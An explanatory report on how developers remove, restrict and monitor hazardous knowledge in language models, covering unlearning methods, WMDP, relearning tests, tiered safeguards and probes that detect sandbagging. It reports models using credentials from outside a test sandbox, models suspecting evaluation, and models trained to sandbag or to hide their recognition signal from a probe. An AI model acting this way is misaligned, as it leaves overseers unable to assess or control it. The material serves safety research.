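# Monitoring whether deployed AI models draw on hazardous knowledge, and how that use shapes their behaviour

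## What it means for a model to draw on hazardous knowledge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers, chemistry manuals and write-ups of computer break-ins. Some of what they learn is hazardous knowledge, meaning information or skill that could materially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry, nuclear physics and cyber attack. Developers deal with it either by removing it from the model or by leaving it in and limiting who can reach it. In both cases they need a way to check, while the public is using the model, whether a given answer depended on that knowledge, and reading the answer is usually not enough to tell.

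Suppose a student asks a chatbot why soap destroys influenza virus but mostly just rinses norovirus away. The chatbot correctly replies that soap breaks up the fatty outer envelope of influenza particles, and that norovirus particles have no such envelope. The model could have produced this harmless answer in several ways. It may have repeated a comparison it met many times in training, read the answer in lecture notes the student pasted in, or worked it out from more general facts about soap, fats and the two viruses. All three can produce identical text, so the reply alone doesn't show which one happened. The same applies to a virology question that a developer would rather leave unanswered. If the developer deleted the memorised answer, the model could still read it in text supplied by the user or work it out from more general facts.

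### Four states, and a counterfactual

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its weights are the billions of numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each token, using those weights. We can distinguish four states of a piece of knowledge. It is *stored* if it is in the weights, even if no prompt ever calls it up. It is *recognised* if it becomes active inside the model during a particular conversation, *used* if it changes the output, and *expressed* if it is visible in the output.

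Holding hazardous knowledge, having it active, using it and expressing it are easy to confuse. A chatbot given the lecture notes may hold the soap comparison in its weights, and the comparison may even be active, without changing the answer. A chatbot that copies a dangerous passage from a user's document expresses knowledge that its weights may never have held. A model that refuses a request may use knowledge without expressing it, if it declined only because it knew enough virology to recognise where the request was heading. Lacking hazardous knowledge can therefore be a drawback. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new settings.

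A model uses a piece of knowledge if its output would change if it lacked that knowledge and were otherwise the same. Its *reliance* on the knowledge is how much the output would change. With the lecture notes in the prompt, reliance on the stored soap comparison is close to zero. Without the notes, a weak model may rely on the comparison heavily. A stronger model may rely on it little because it can derive the answer, but its reliance on the general facts about soap and envelopes would then be high. Reliance therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the piece of knowledge, so no single figure describes a model as a whole. Nobody can directly observe how a model would behave without the knowledge, so measuring reliance requires a second version that lacks it, and it is hard to build one that differs in nothing else.

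### Removing knowledge

Data filtering is the earliest intervention. The developer leaves hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns their contents. But *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that users who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) may put the knowledge back.

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. The training in Li and colleagues' method has two opposing parts. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer away from their original values. The version in an early preprint computes the direction of the push by comparing the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice in some subject with those when a prompt calls it an expert. The later version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, pushes towards fixed random noise.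 On ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, the training penalises any drift from the original activations.

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can control what a model is able to do. They argue that facts are fairly local, while capabilities arise from combining many pieces of knowledge, so a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge it still has. The soap example shows the same problem when the third route is left open. Unlearning may also suppress knowledge without erasing it.

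To check whether removal has worked, researchers usually measure a model's hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test that Li and colleagues published along with their removal method. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The preprint has 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in the UK government's library of evaluations. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, and it writes no explanation.

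WMDP uses proxy questions because a public exam on weapons would itself be a hazard. The question writers sorted knowledge into three levels: general science worth keeping, expert knowledge such as advanced virology, and weapons knowledge itself. WMDP tests the middle level, on the theory that its contents are precursors, neighbours or components of weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this theory by using 122 biosecurity questions, which they had withdrawn during the writing as too sensitive to publish, as a private exam. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more sensitive facts of the same kind. It gives less support to claims about practical ability, because the private exam was also multiple choice.

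Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Their unlearning method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. On a broad exam of general knowledge, the two models lost 1.5 and 3.9 points.

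### Restricting knowledge

The most common restriction is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. A developer can also add classifiers, separate systems that inspect the model's traffic and block some of it, but these also leave the stored knowledge intact. Access tiers make the restriction depend on who is asking. Li and colleagues proposed tiers for knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do, with everyday users getting the unlearned model and approved security professionals and virologists getting the original. A more recent idea is to confine one domain's knowledge to a module, a set of parameters that the operator can switch off separately. Switching it off for one user should have an effect similar to removing the knowledge,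 without changing the model for anyone else.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used access tiers since June 2026 for a model it releases under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations, at first in the life sciences, with cybersecurity to follow.

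Fable 5.1's safeguards for cyber requests work in two stages. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, screens all traffic and flags cyber-related conversations. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the safeguards use both its assessment and the probe's output to determine whether to block a request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

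With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test version of Firefox that lacked the browser's outer defences. Fable 5.1 has the same weights and the same skill, but its classifiers fired consistently on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic tried, so a Fable user in effect gets the cyber performance of Opus 4.8. Anyone who judged Fable 5.1's stored knowledge from its answers would badly underestimate it.

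Anthropic draws the line by task as well as by subject. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but the safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. In biology, Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known weapon, so it applies safeguards as though the model could.

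### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as requests for exploits and ordinary programming questions, and records the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, for which the researcher fits a multiplier for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. Someone then has to choose the score above which the system raises a flag.

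The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags. A low rate can be misleading when harmful requests are rare. If a monitor screens a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones, and catches all hundred with a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

Companies more often publish how many requests they block, which doesn't measure how often their models draw on hazardous knowledge. When the first pair of models came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions on average triggered a safeguard, a figure that includes both justified and mistaken blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still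 blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic released the current pair on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer blocks are an improvement if the blocks that were removed were mistakes, but a count of blocks cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

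Researchers often compare monitors using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still raise too many false alarms for a service with millions of users, because the measure averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose.

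### Three questions for a monitor

Before choosing a monitor, a developer has to decide what to measure. One option is whether the model has hazardous knowledge, which exams such as WMDP can help show before release. Mythos 5.1, for instance, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. But refusals can lower a model's score even when it knows the answers, so Anthropic took several of the model's biology scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards.

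High exam scores do not show whether a model is using hazardous knowledge in a particular conversation. The probe on Fable 5.1 does examine live conversations, but it flags traffic related to cyber security, and a model can discuss a dangerous subject without drawing on hazardous knowledge.

The remaining question is whether using the knowledge changes a model's conduct, meaning what it does beyond the content of its answers, such as whether it declines, misleads its user or oversteps its permissions. Conduct does not depend on skill alone. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability-discovery results of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. The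 more skilled Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. It is unclear how far the lower figure carries over to ordinary use, because the 5.2 models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested.

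## Testing whether removed knowledge is still in the weights

After Li and colleagues' unlearning, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on the WMDP biology questions in their standard multiple-choice format. We can't tell from this score whether the facts are gone from the weights or are still there but something stops the model from using them. The difference matters because a jailbreak or a little further training can bring back knowledge that the model still stores.

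### What a low score leaves open

Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods, including Li and colleagues', in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They found that simply rephrasing a question, or putting five example questions with answers first, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Such an increase is possible only if accuracy starts below 10%, far less than the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so part of the original drop was probably a failure to give any usable answer. Further training on unrelated data, which could hardly have taught the models the missing facts, also restored almost all of their earlier performance.

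Multiple-choice scores can also be too high. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model with no knowledge of virology could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing, and a higher score after an intervention may only mean that the model has started using such cues. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the model is not shown the options together. The researchers instead measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately, and correct for the answer's length.

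### How misdirection works

Li and colleagues' method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Before training, the developer picks a layer of the network, a random direction u of length 1, and a number c that sets the strength of the push. These stay fixed while training minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses.

The forget loss applies to hazardous text. If h(t) stands for the model's activations at the chosen layer for token t, the loss is the squared distance between those activations and the target c·u, added up over the tokens:

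forget loss = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

The retain loss applies to ordinary text. It compares h(t) with h₀(t), the activations that the original model had for the same token:

retain loss = Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The developer multiplies the retain loss by a weight, α, before adding it to the forget loss. A smaller α makes unlearning stronger but does more damage to everything else the model has learned.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology paper with activations (1, 2) then has a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, which training reduces by changing the weights. A token in an encyclopedia article about cathedrals starts with a retain loss of zero, and any change in its activations raises that loss. By the end of training, activations on virology text lie near (6, 8) whatever the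 sentence is about. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input for every virology question, and the model often replies with gibberish, though it still writes normally about cathedrals.

Neither loss refers to any particular fact. Training can lower the forget loss either by erasing knowledge from the weights or by adding the same large, meaningless signal whenever the text looks hazardous. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a significant proportion of RMU's effect to this added noise rather than to direct removal of the knowledge. They also note that the method may fail if the activations for harmful text are larger than the noise. A later variant called adaptive RMU scales the noise to avoid this.

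If noise hides the knowledge, cancelling the noise should bring the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers cancelled this kind of noise inside a model that had undergone unlearning on WMDP. The model's biology accuracy returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. The researchers changed no weights and gave the model no biology to learn, so the weights must still have held the answers. They concluded that existing unlearning methods are about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. However, the test was multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent explanation.

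Another way to compare unlearning methods is to measure what they change inside the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) did this for 12 methods on four models. Their main measure is based on how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each weight. For a given body of text, they take the slope of the error with respect to each weight, square it and average it over the text. They then calculate how much these values change after unlearning, as a percentage of their original size. They do this separately for hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields and general text.

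On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, RMU shifted the sensitivities by 7.05% for hazardous text, 6.04% for harmless text on biology and computer security, and 0.24% for general text. It therefore affected the harmless biology and computer security text nearly as much as its target, and the difference between the two is smaller than the margin of error on the 6.04% figure (±1.19). Three other methods shifted the sensitivities for hazardous text by less than 0.1%. Across all the methods compared, some that looked similar on tests of forgetting had changed their models in very different ways. Ataee and Triantafillou do not treat a large shift as proof of removal, and the kind of noise that RMU adds would presumably also cause one.

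### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model on text from that world and then unlearned the date. If unlearning truly removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In mathematical notation,

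I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only covers answers that nobody could guess. A model can work out that the organisation is less than a million years old without having read the date.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They collect independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and train the model to unlearn both. Then they retrain the model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V.

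Suppose T includes the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V includes the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the first fact doesn't help with the second. If retraining on facts like the first makes the model much better at questions like the second, the dates in V must have come from the weights, because the retraining data did not contain them. Unlearning had probably suppressed both sets in the same way, so that reversing the suppression for T also reversed it for V. In simpler relearning tests, researchers retrain a model on the same kind of material they test it on, so they cannot easily tell whether it recovered the knowledge or learned it again.

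Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They used dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general exam called MMLU, a reduced version of WMDP, and random birthdays of invented people. Many WMDP questions overlap, which would have leaked answers from the retraining set T to the test set V, so they kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. In each run, they retrained on 628 of these and tested on the other 157. They used plain statements for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format.

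They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at the rest. They measured each method's recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For knowledge from the models' main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

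The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 64%, a model that guesses and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 39%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 56%, which is far above chance. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU in one experiment to unlearn dates so aggressively that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of what the model was supposed to have lost.

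Two checks support their reading of these results. To test whether T revealed answers to V, they retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. They also built a model that still contained the knowledge it was trained to suppress. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to suppress some of those birthdays while changing only the second half, so the birthdays stayed in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the retraining test brought it back to 83%.

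The one exception came from the invented birthdays, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far from guessing, but after RMU it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, making them easier to remove. If so, researchers who test unlearning on made-up facts they have implanted will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from a model's main training.

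The retraining test is better at showing that knowledge remains than at showing that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might leave V hidden. Probes can also miss remaining knowledge, because a model can store knowledge that never becomes readable in its activations during a test. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail to reach high accuracy on RMU models, even though jailbreaks still extract the knowledge.

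### Newer unlearning methods

Several newer methods aim to withstand retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why older ones do not. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along a long tail of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few high-variance directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is about

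1 − exp(−a·σ²·n)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. If a·σ²·n equals 3 for some direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss. An earlier technique called CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) does something similar to each weight update. Xiao and colleagues added MCU, CIR or both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which disrupts the parts of each layer where models seem to store many of their facts. They then ran Deeb and Roger's retraining test on Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model had scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on general knowledge.

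| Method | Cyber score after unlearning (%) | Cyber score after retraining (%) | General knowledge after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

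RMU on its own failed much as it had in 2024. With the best combination, the model ended at 31.6%, not far above guessing, and kept almost all of its general knowledge. Adding MCU to RMU made little difference unless CIR was also used, so the improvement depends on the combination. On biology, where the original model scored 64.0%, retraining raised the RMU model's score from 26.7% to 49.8%. Adding CIR lowered the score after retraining only slightly, to 47.6%.

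The 31.6% is encouraging, but a more thorough search might recover more. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning. After trying many retraining settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar contrast for negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat hazardous text as a bad answer. Zephyr-7B scored about 26% on WMDP's biology questions after NPO, and 51% after three passes of relearning. In a test with 60 relearning samples, it scored 63% after plain NPO and 36% after NPO with an added defence called BECON. The samples came from the biology material that NPO was supposed to remove. Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, this one did not separate the material into independent facts, so the model may have learned some of the answers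 afresh. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO is weak because small changes to the weights it produces are enough to reverse the unlearning.

### Models that never learned the facts

A natural standard for any of these methods is a model trained from the start without the unwanted data. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, use this standard to define residual knowledge in image-recognition systems. An unlearned system has residual knowledge if it still recognises slightly altered versions of the images it was meant to forget, when a system retrained without those images does not. Their concern was privacy, and they show that some residual knowledge is inevitable when inputs have very many dimensions. Retraining a modern language model from scratch is usually too expensive to make this comparison.

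O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some on data that included hazardous biology and some on data filtered to remove it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched every document for terms from a list of hazardous topics and kept those with fewer than two. The strictest version dropped all the others, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small language classifier in the last phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside biology.

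The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, but the models still did not catch up with the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering resists this kind of retraining more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an after-training method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on harmful text.

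In this experiment, unlike Deeb and Roger's, the fine-tuning text covered the same subjects as the test, so any improvement could have been new learning. But the filtered models needed a lot of training, whereas unlearned models recover much of their lost knowledge from a few hundred questions about other facts. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. They also stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the results come from small models with modest knowledge. One type of attack on the models' internal activations raised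 the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the models could not compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the models had picked up test-taking tricks.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another language model write a question about each. They tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt, and models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models, including the filtered ones, worse at using hazardous passages even when the passage contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

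Hazardous information can also reach a filtered or unlearned model through an uploaded document, a search result or the output of another tool. A monitor therefore has to cover these inputs as well as the user's questions and the model's stored knowledge. A test of the weights would correctly show that the model lacks the information, but would not detect it in the conversation.

How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could often use the same tool, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker when the difficult part is understanding or combining the search results. They also see a use for the same property in models that companies run on their own servers. A provider could keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights, store it in a database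 and connect the database only for trusted users. Each use of the knowledge would then require a lookup that the provider could record, which is easier to monitor than recall from the weights.

### Dangerous ability from harmless parts

Tests for individual facts don't show what a model can work out from the facts it keeps. Barez and colleagues argue that checking whether a model can reproduce particular training examples is too weak a test of unlearning. They want evidence that the knowledge stays inaccessible under deliberate attack, in unfamiliar contexts and over long interactions, and that the model cannot rebuild the lost ability by another route. They give the example of a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits but reconstructs an exploit from basic programming concepts. Most evaluations measure a model immediately after unlearning, before any of this could happen.

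The retraining test cannot detect this kind of reconstruction, because it requires facts that nobody could infer from other facts. The earlier comparison of what soap does to influenza and norovirus would be a bad item for the test, because a model that answered correctly might have worked out the answer rather than retained it in its weights. Deeb and Roger accept that their method does not cover abilities such as programming, which they see no easy way to divide into independent halves.

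Barez and colleagues describe removal as getting harder in stages. A developer can identify a single training document fairly easily. General knowledge is harder to remove because it comes from many documents, and dual-use knowledge is harder still because whether it is dangerous depends on who uses it and for what. The hardest case is an ability that emerges when a model combines language, reasoning and ordinary technical knowledge, since no particular set of documents is responsible for it. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model that lacks one route to making a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect.

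They support this with examples and reasoning, but do not measure how often models reconstruct removed knowledge. The risk probably grows as models get better at reasoning, but WMDP cannot measure it because its questions test separate pieces of knowledge. A more direct check would give a model a complete task of comparable difficulty with a harmless goal, and compare its success before and after the removal.

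## Telling ignorance from concealment

A question-and-answer test measures what a model knows only if the model tries to answer correctly. Suppose a multiple-choice exam asks which of influenza, norovirus, measles and herpes simplex has no fatty envelope. The answer is norovirus. A model may answer measles because it never learned this and is guessing, or because it knows the answer and is choosing a wrong one on purpose, and the exam result would be the same either way.

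Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A developer who mistakes sandbagging for ignorance may release a model with too few safeguards, or conclude that unlearning has worked when the model is only withholding its answers.

Clumsy sandbagging can show up in the scores. A model that scores far below chance must be identifying the right answers to avoid them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes another sign, a drift towards certain answer positions in models told to underperform, but its author warns against relying on this sign alone. A model that mixed right and wrong answers to resemble a weaker model might show neither sign, so several researchers have looked for the hidden answer inside the model instead.

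### Recognising the answer among decoys

The Concealed Information Test is a forensic method for detecting knowledge that a suspect won't admit. The examiner names a true detail of the crime, such as the stolen object, among several plausible decoys and measures how strongly the suspect responds to each. A suspect who recognises the object tends to respond more strongly to it, while one who doesn't has no reason to single it out. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations.

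The method, called Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), begins with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the researcher records the activations x at the last token of every option, at one chosen layer. Subtracting the average for the wrong options from the activations for the correct one gives a difference, and the average of these differences over all the questions is a direction, w:

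w = average over questions of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options)

For a new question, PIR multiplies each option's activations by w, number by number, and adds up the products. It treats the option with the highest total as the one the model recognises as correct.

Suppose each activation were a list of two numbers and w were (2, 0). If the virus question produced activations of (0.5, 2) for influenza, (2.5, 1) for norovirus, (1, 3) for measles and (0, 1) for herpes simplex, the scores would be 1, 5, 2 and 0. PIR would pick norovirus even if the model answered measles. The gap between the top score and the score of the model's answer, here 5 − 2 = 3, indicates how likely the model is to be hiding something.

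PIR uses the decoys for comparison, so it needs neither a separate honest model nor a large collection of true and false statements. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, ten known questions were enough to find the hidden answer 82% of the time. When Dingeto fitted the direction on WMDP questions, it also worked on the general exam MMLU, where it found 81.5% of the answers.

A poorly designed version of this test could succeed without detecting any hidden knowledge. If there are only two options and the model always lies, a probe can predict the model's answer and pick the other. One such probe scored 98.5% but fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, a check that PIR passed.

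### What PIR found

Dingeto first instructed eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. PIR identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models did not know, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, so the unknown group probably includes some questions that the models partly knew.

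Dingeto also tested versions of Gemma 2 9B that conceal answers because of their training. Other researchers had built two of these, one that performs well only when the prompt contains a password and one that had undergone circuit breaking. The table gives PIR's accuracy on questions the model knew before that training and on questions it never knew.

| Change to Gemma 2 9B | Known questions (%) | Unknown questions (%) |
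|---|---|---|
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85 | 30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 63 | 34 |
| Password lock | 93 | about 30 |
| Circuit breaking | 90 | about 30 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 39 | 35 |

PIR found concealed answers least often in the model that imitated a weaker one. Of these models, that one probably behaves most like a careful sandbagger would.

To test whether the model uses the direction w, Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. The model might only have become more likely to output that option's letter, so Dingeto also tried adding, at the same tokens, the direction that promotes the letter. That had no effect. The direction w therefore has some causal influence on the answer, but the steering failed about four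 times in five, and removing w did not show that the model needs it.

RMU lowered PIR's accuracy from 85% to 39%, about the same as for facts the model never knew. Two other open models showed similar drops, although Zephyr-7B stayed at 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO. Dingeto treats a reading this low as evidence that the knowledge is gone. That is hard to reconcile with Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining on unrelated facts can recover knowledge after RMU. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. A low PIR reading shows only that the model did not recognise the answer during the test. The knowledge may still be stored, and PIR cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

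When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, PIR's accuracy also fell on biology, from 91% to 68%, and on chemistry, from 76% to 51%. An auditor who saw only the lower biology figure might conclude that the developer had tried to remove biology knowledge too.

### Using the signal on a deployed model

An auditor usually has no list of correct answers for a deployed model. Dingeto therefore fits w on a copy of the model from before the sandbagging training or unlearning, and uses the gap between the recognised answer and the given one to separate hidden answers from unknown ones. For the model that answers correctly only after a trigger, this method had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outputs and their probabilities. For the password-locked model, the figures were 0.89 and 0.85, and combining the two detectors raised the AUROC to 0.93.

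Internal signals help most when the model lies confidently. The password-locked and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which a detector can measure from the output probabilities. Dingeto separately compared false and honest answers, in only one model. As the false answers became more confident, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUROC of the detector using internal signals stayed near 0.95.

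PIR can also handle questions without fixed options by sampling several answers from the model and treating them as the candidates. For a model trained to sandbag on trivia questions, this version had an AUROC of 0.78. It would not work for open-ended reasoning, where there is no short list of possible answers.

A model can also learn to defeat the test. Dingeto trained one to sandbag while keeping its recognition signal as small as possible. PIR's accuracy fell to 34%, compared with 31% for unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. The model answered 71% of questions correctly when the trigger was present but only 11% without it. The lower score is well below chance, so the model must still have been working out the right answers. Even without such training, a detector may not carry over to new cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head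 functional networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for deception varied from model to model and generalised poorly across types of deception.

### Concealment that nobody built for an experiment

Researchers trained most of these models to hide answers as test cases, and such artificial behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, two open models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. Both often state falsehoods about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts.

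The test set has 90 questions on 12 subjects. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 candidates and kept those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, favouring questions that drew false answers over those that drew refusals. For each question, they collected facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and checked them with another model, ending up with more than 1,500 facts. A grading model then scored each answer for honesty from 0 to 100 and recorded which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted.

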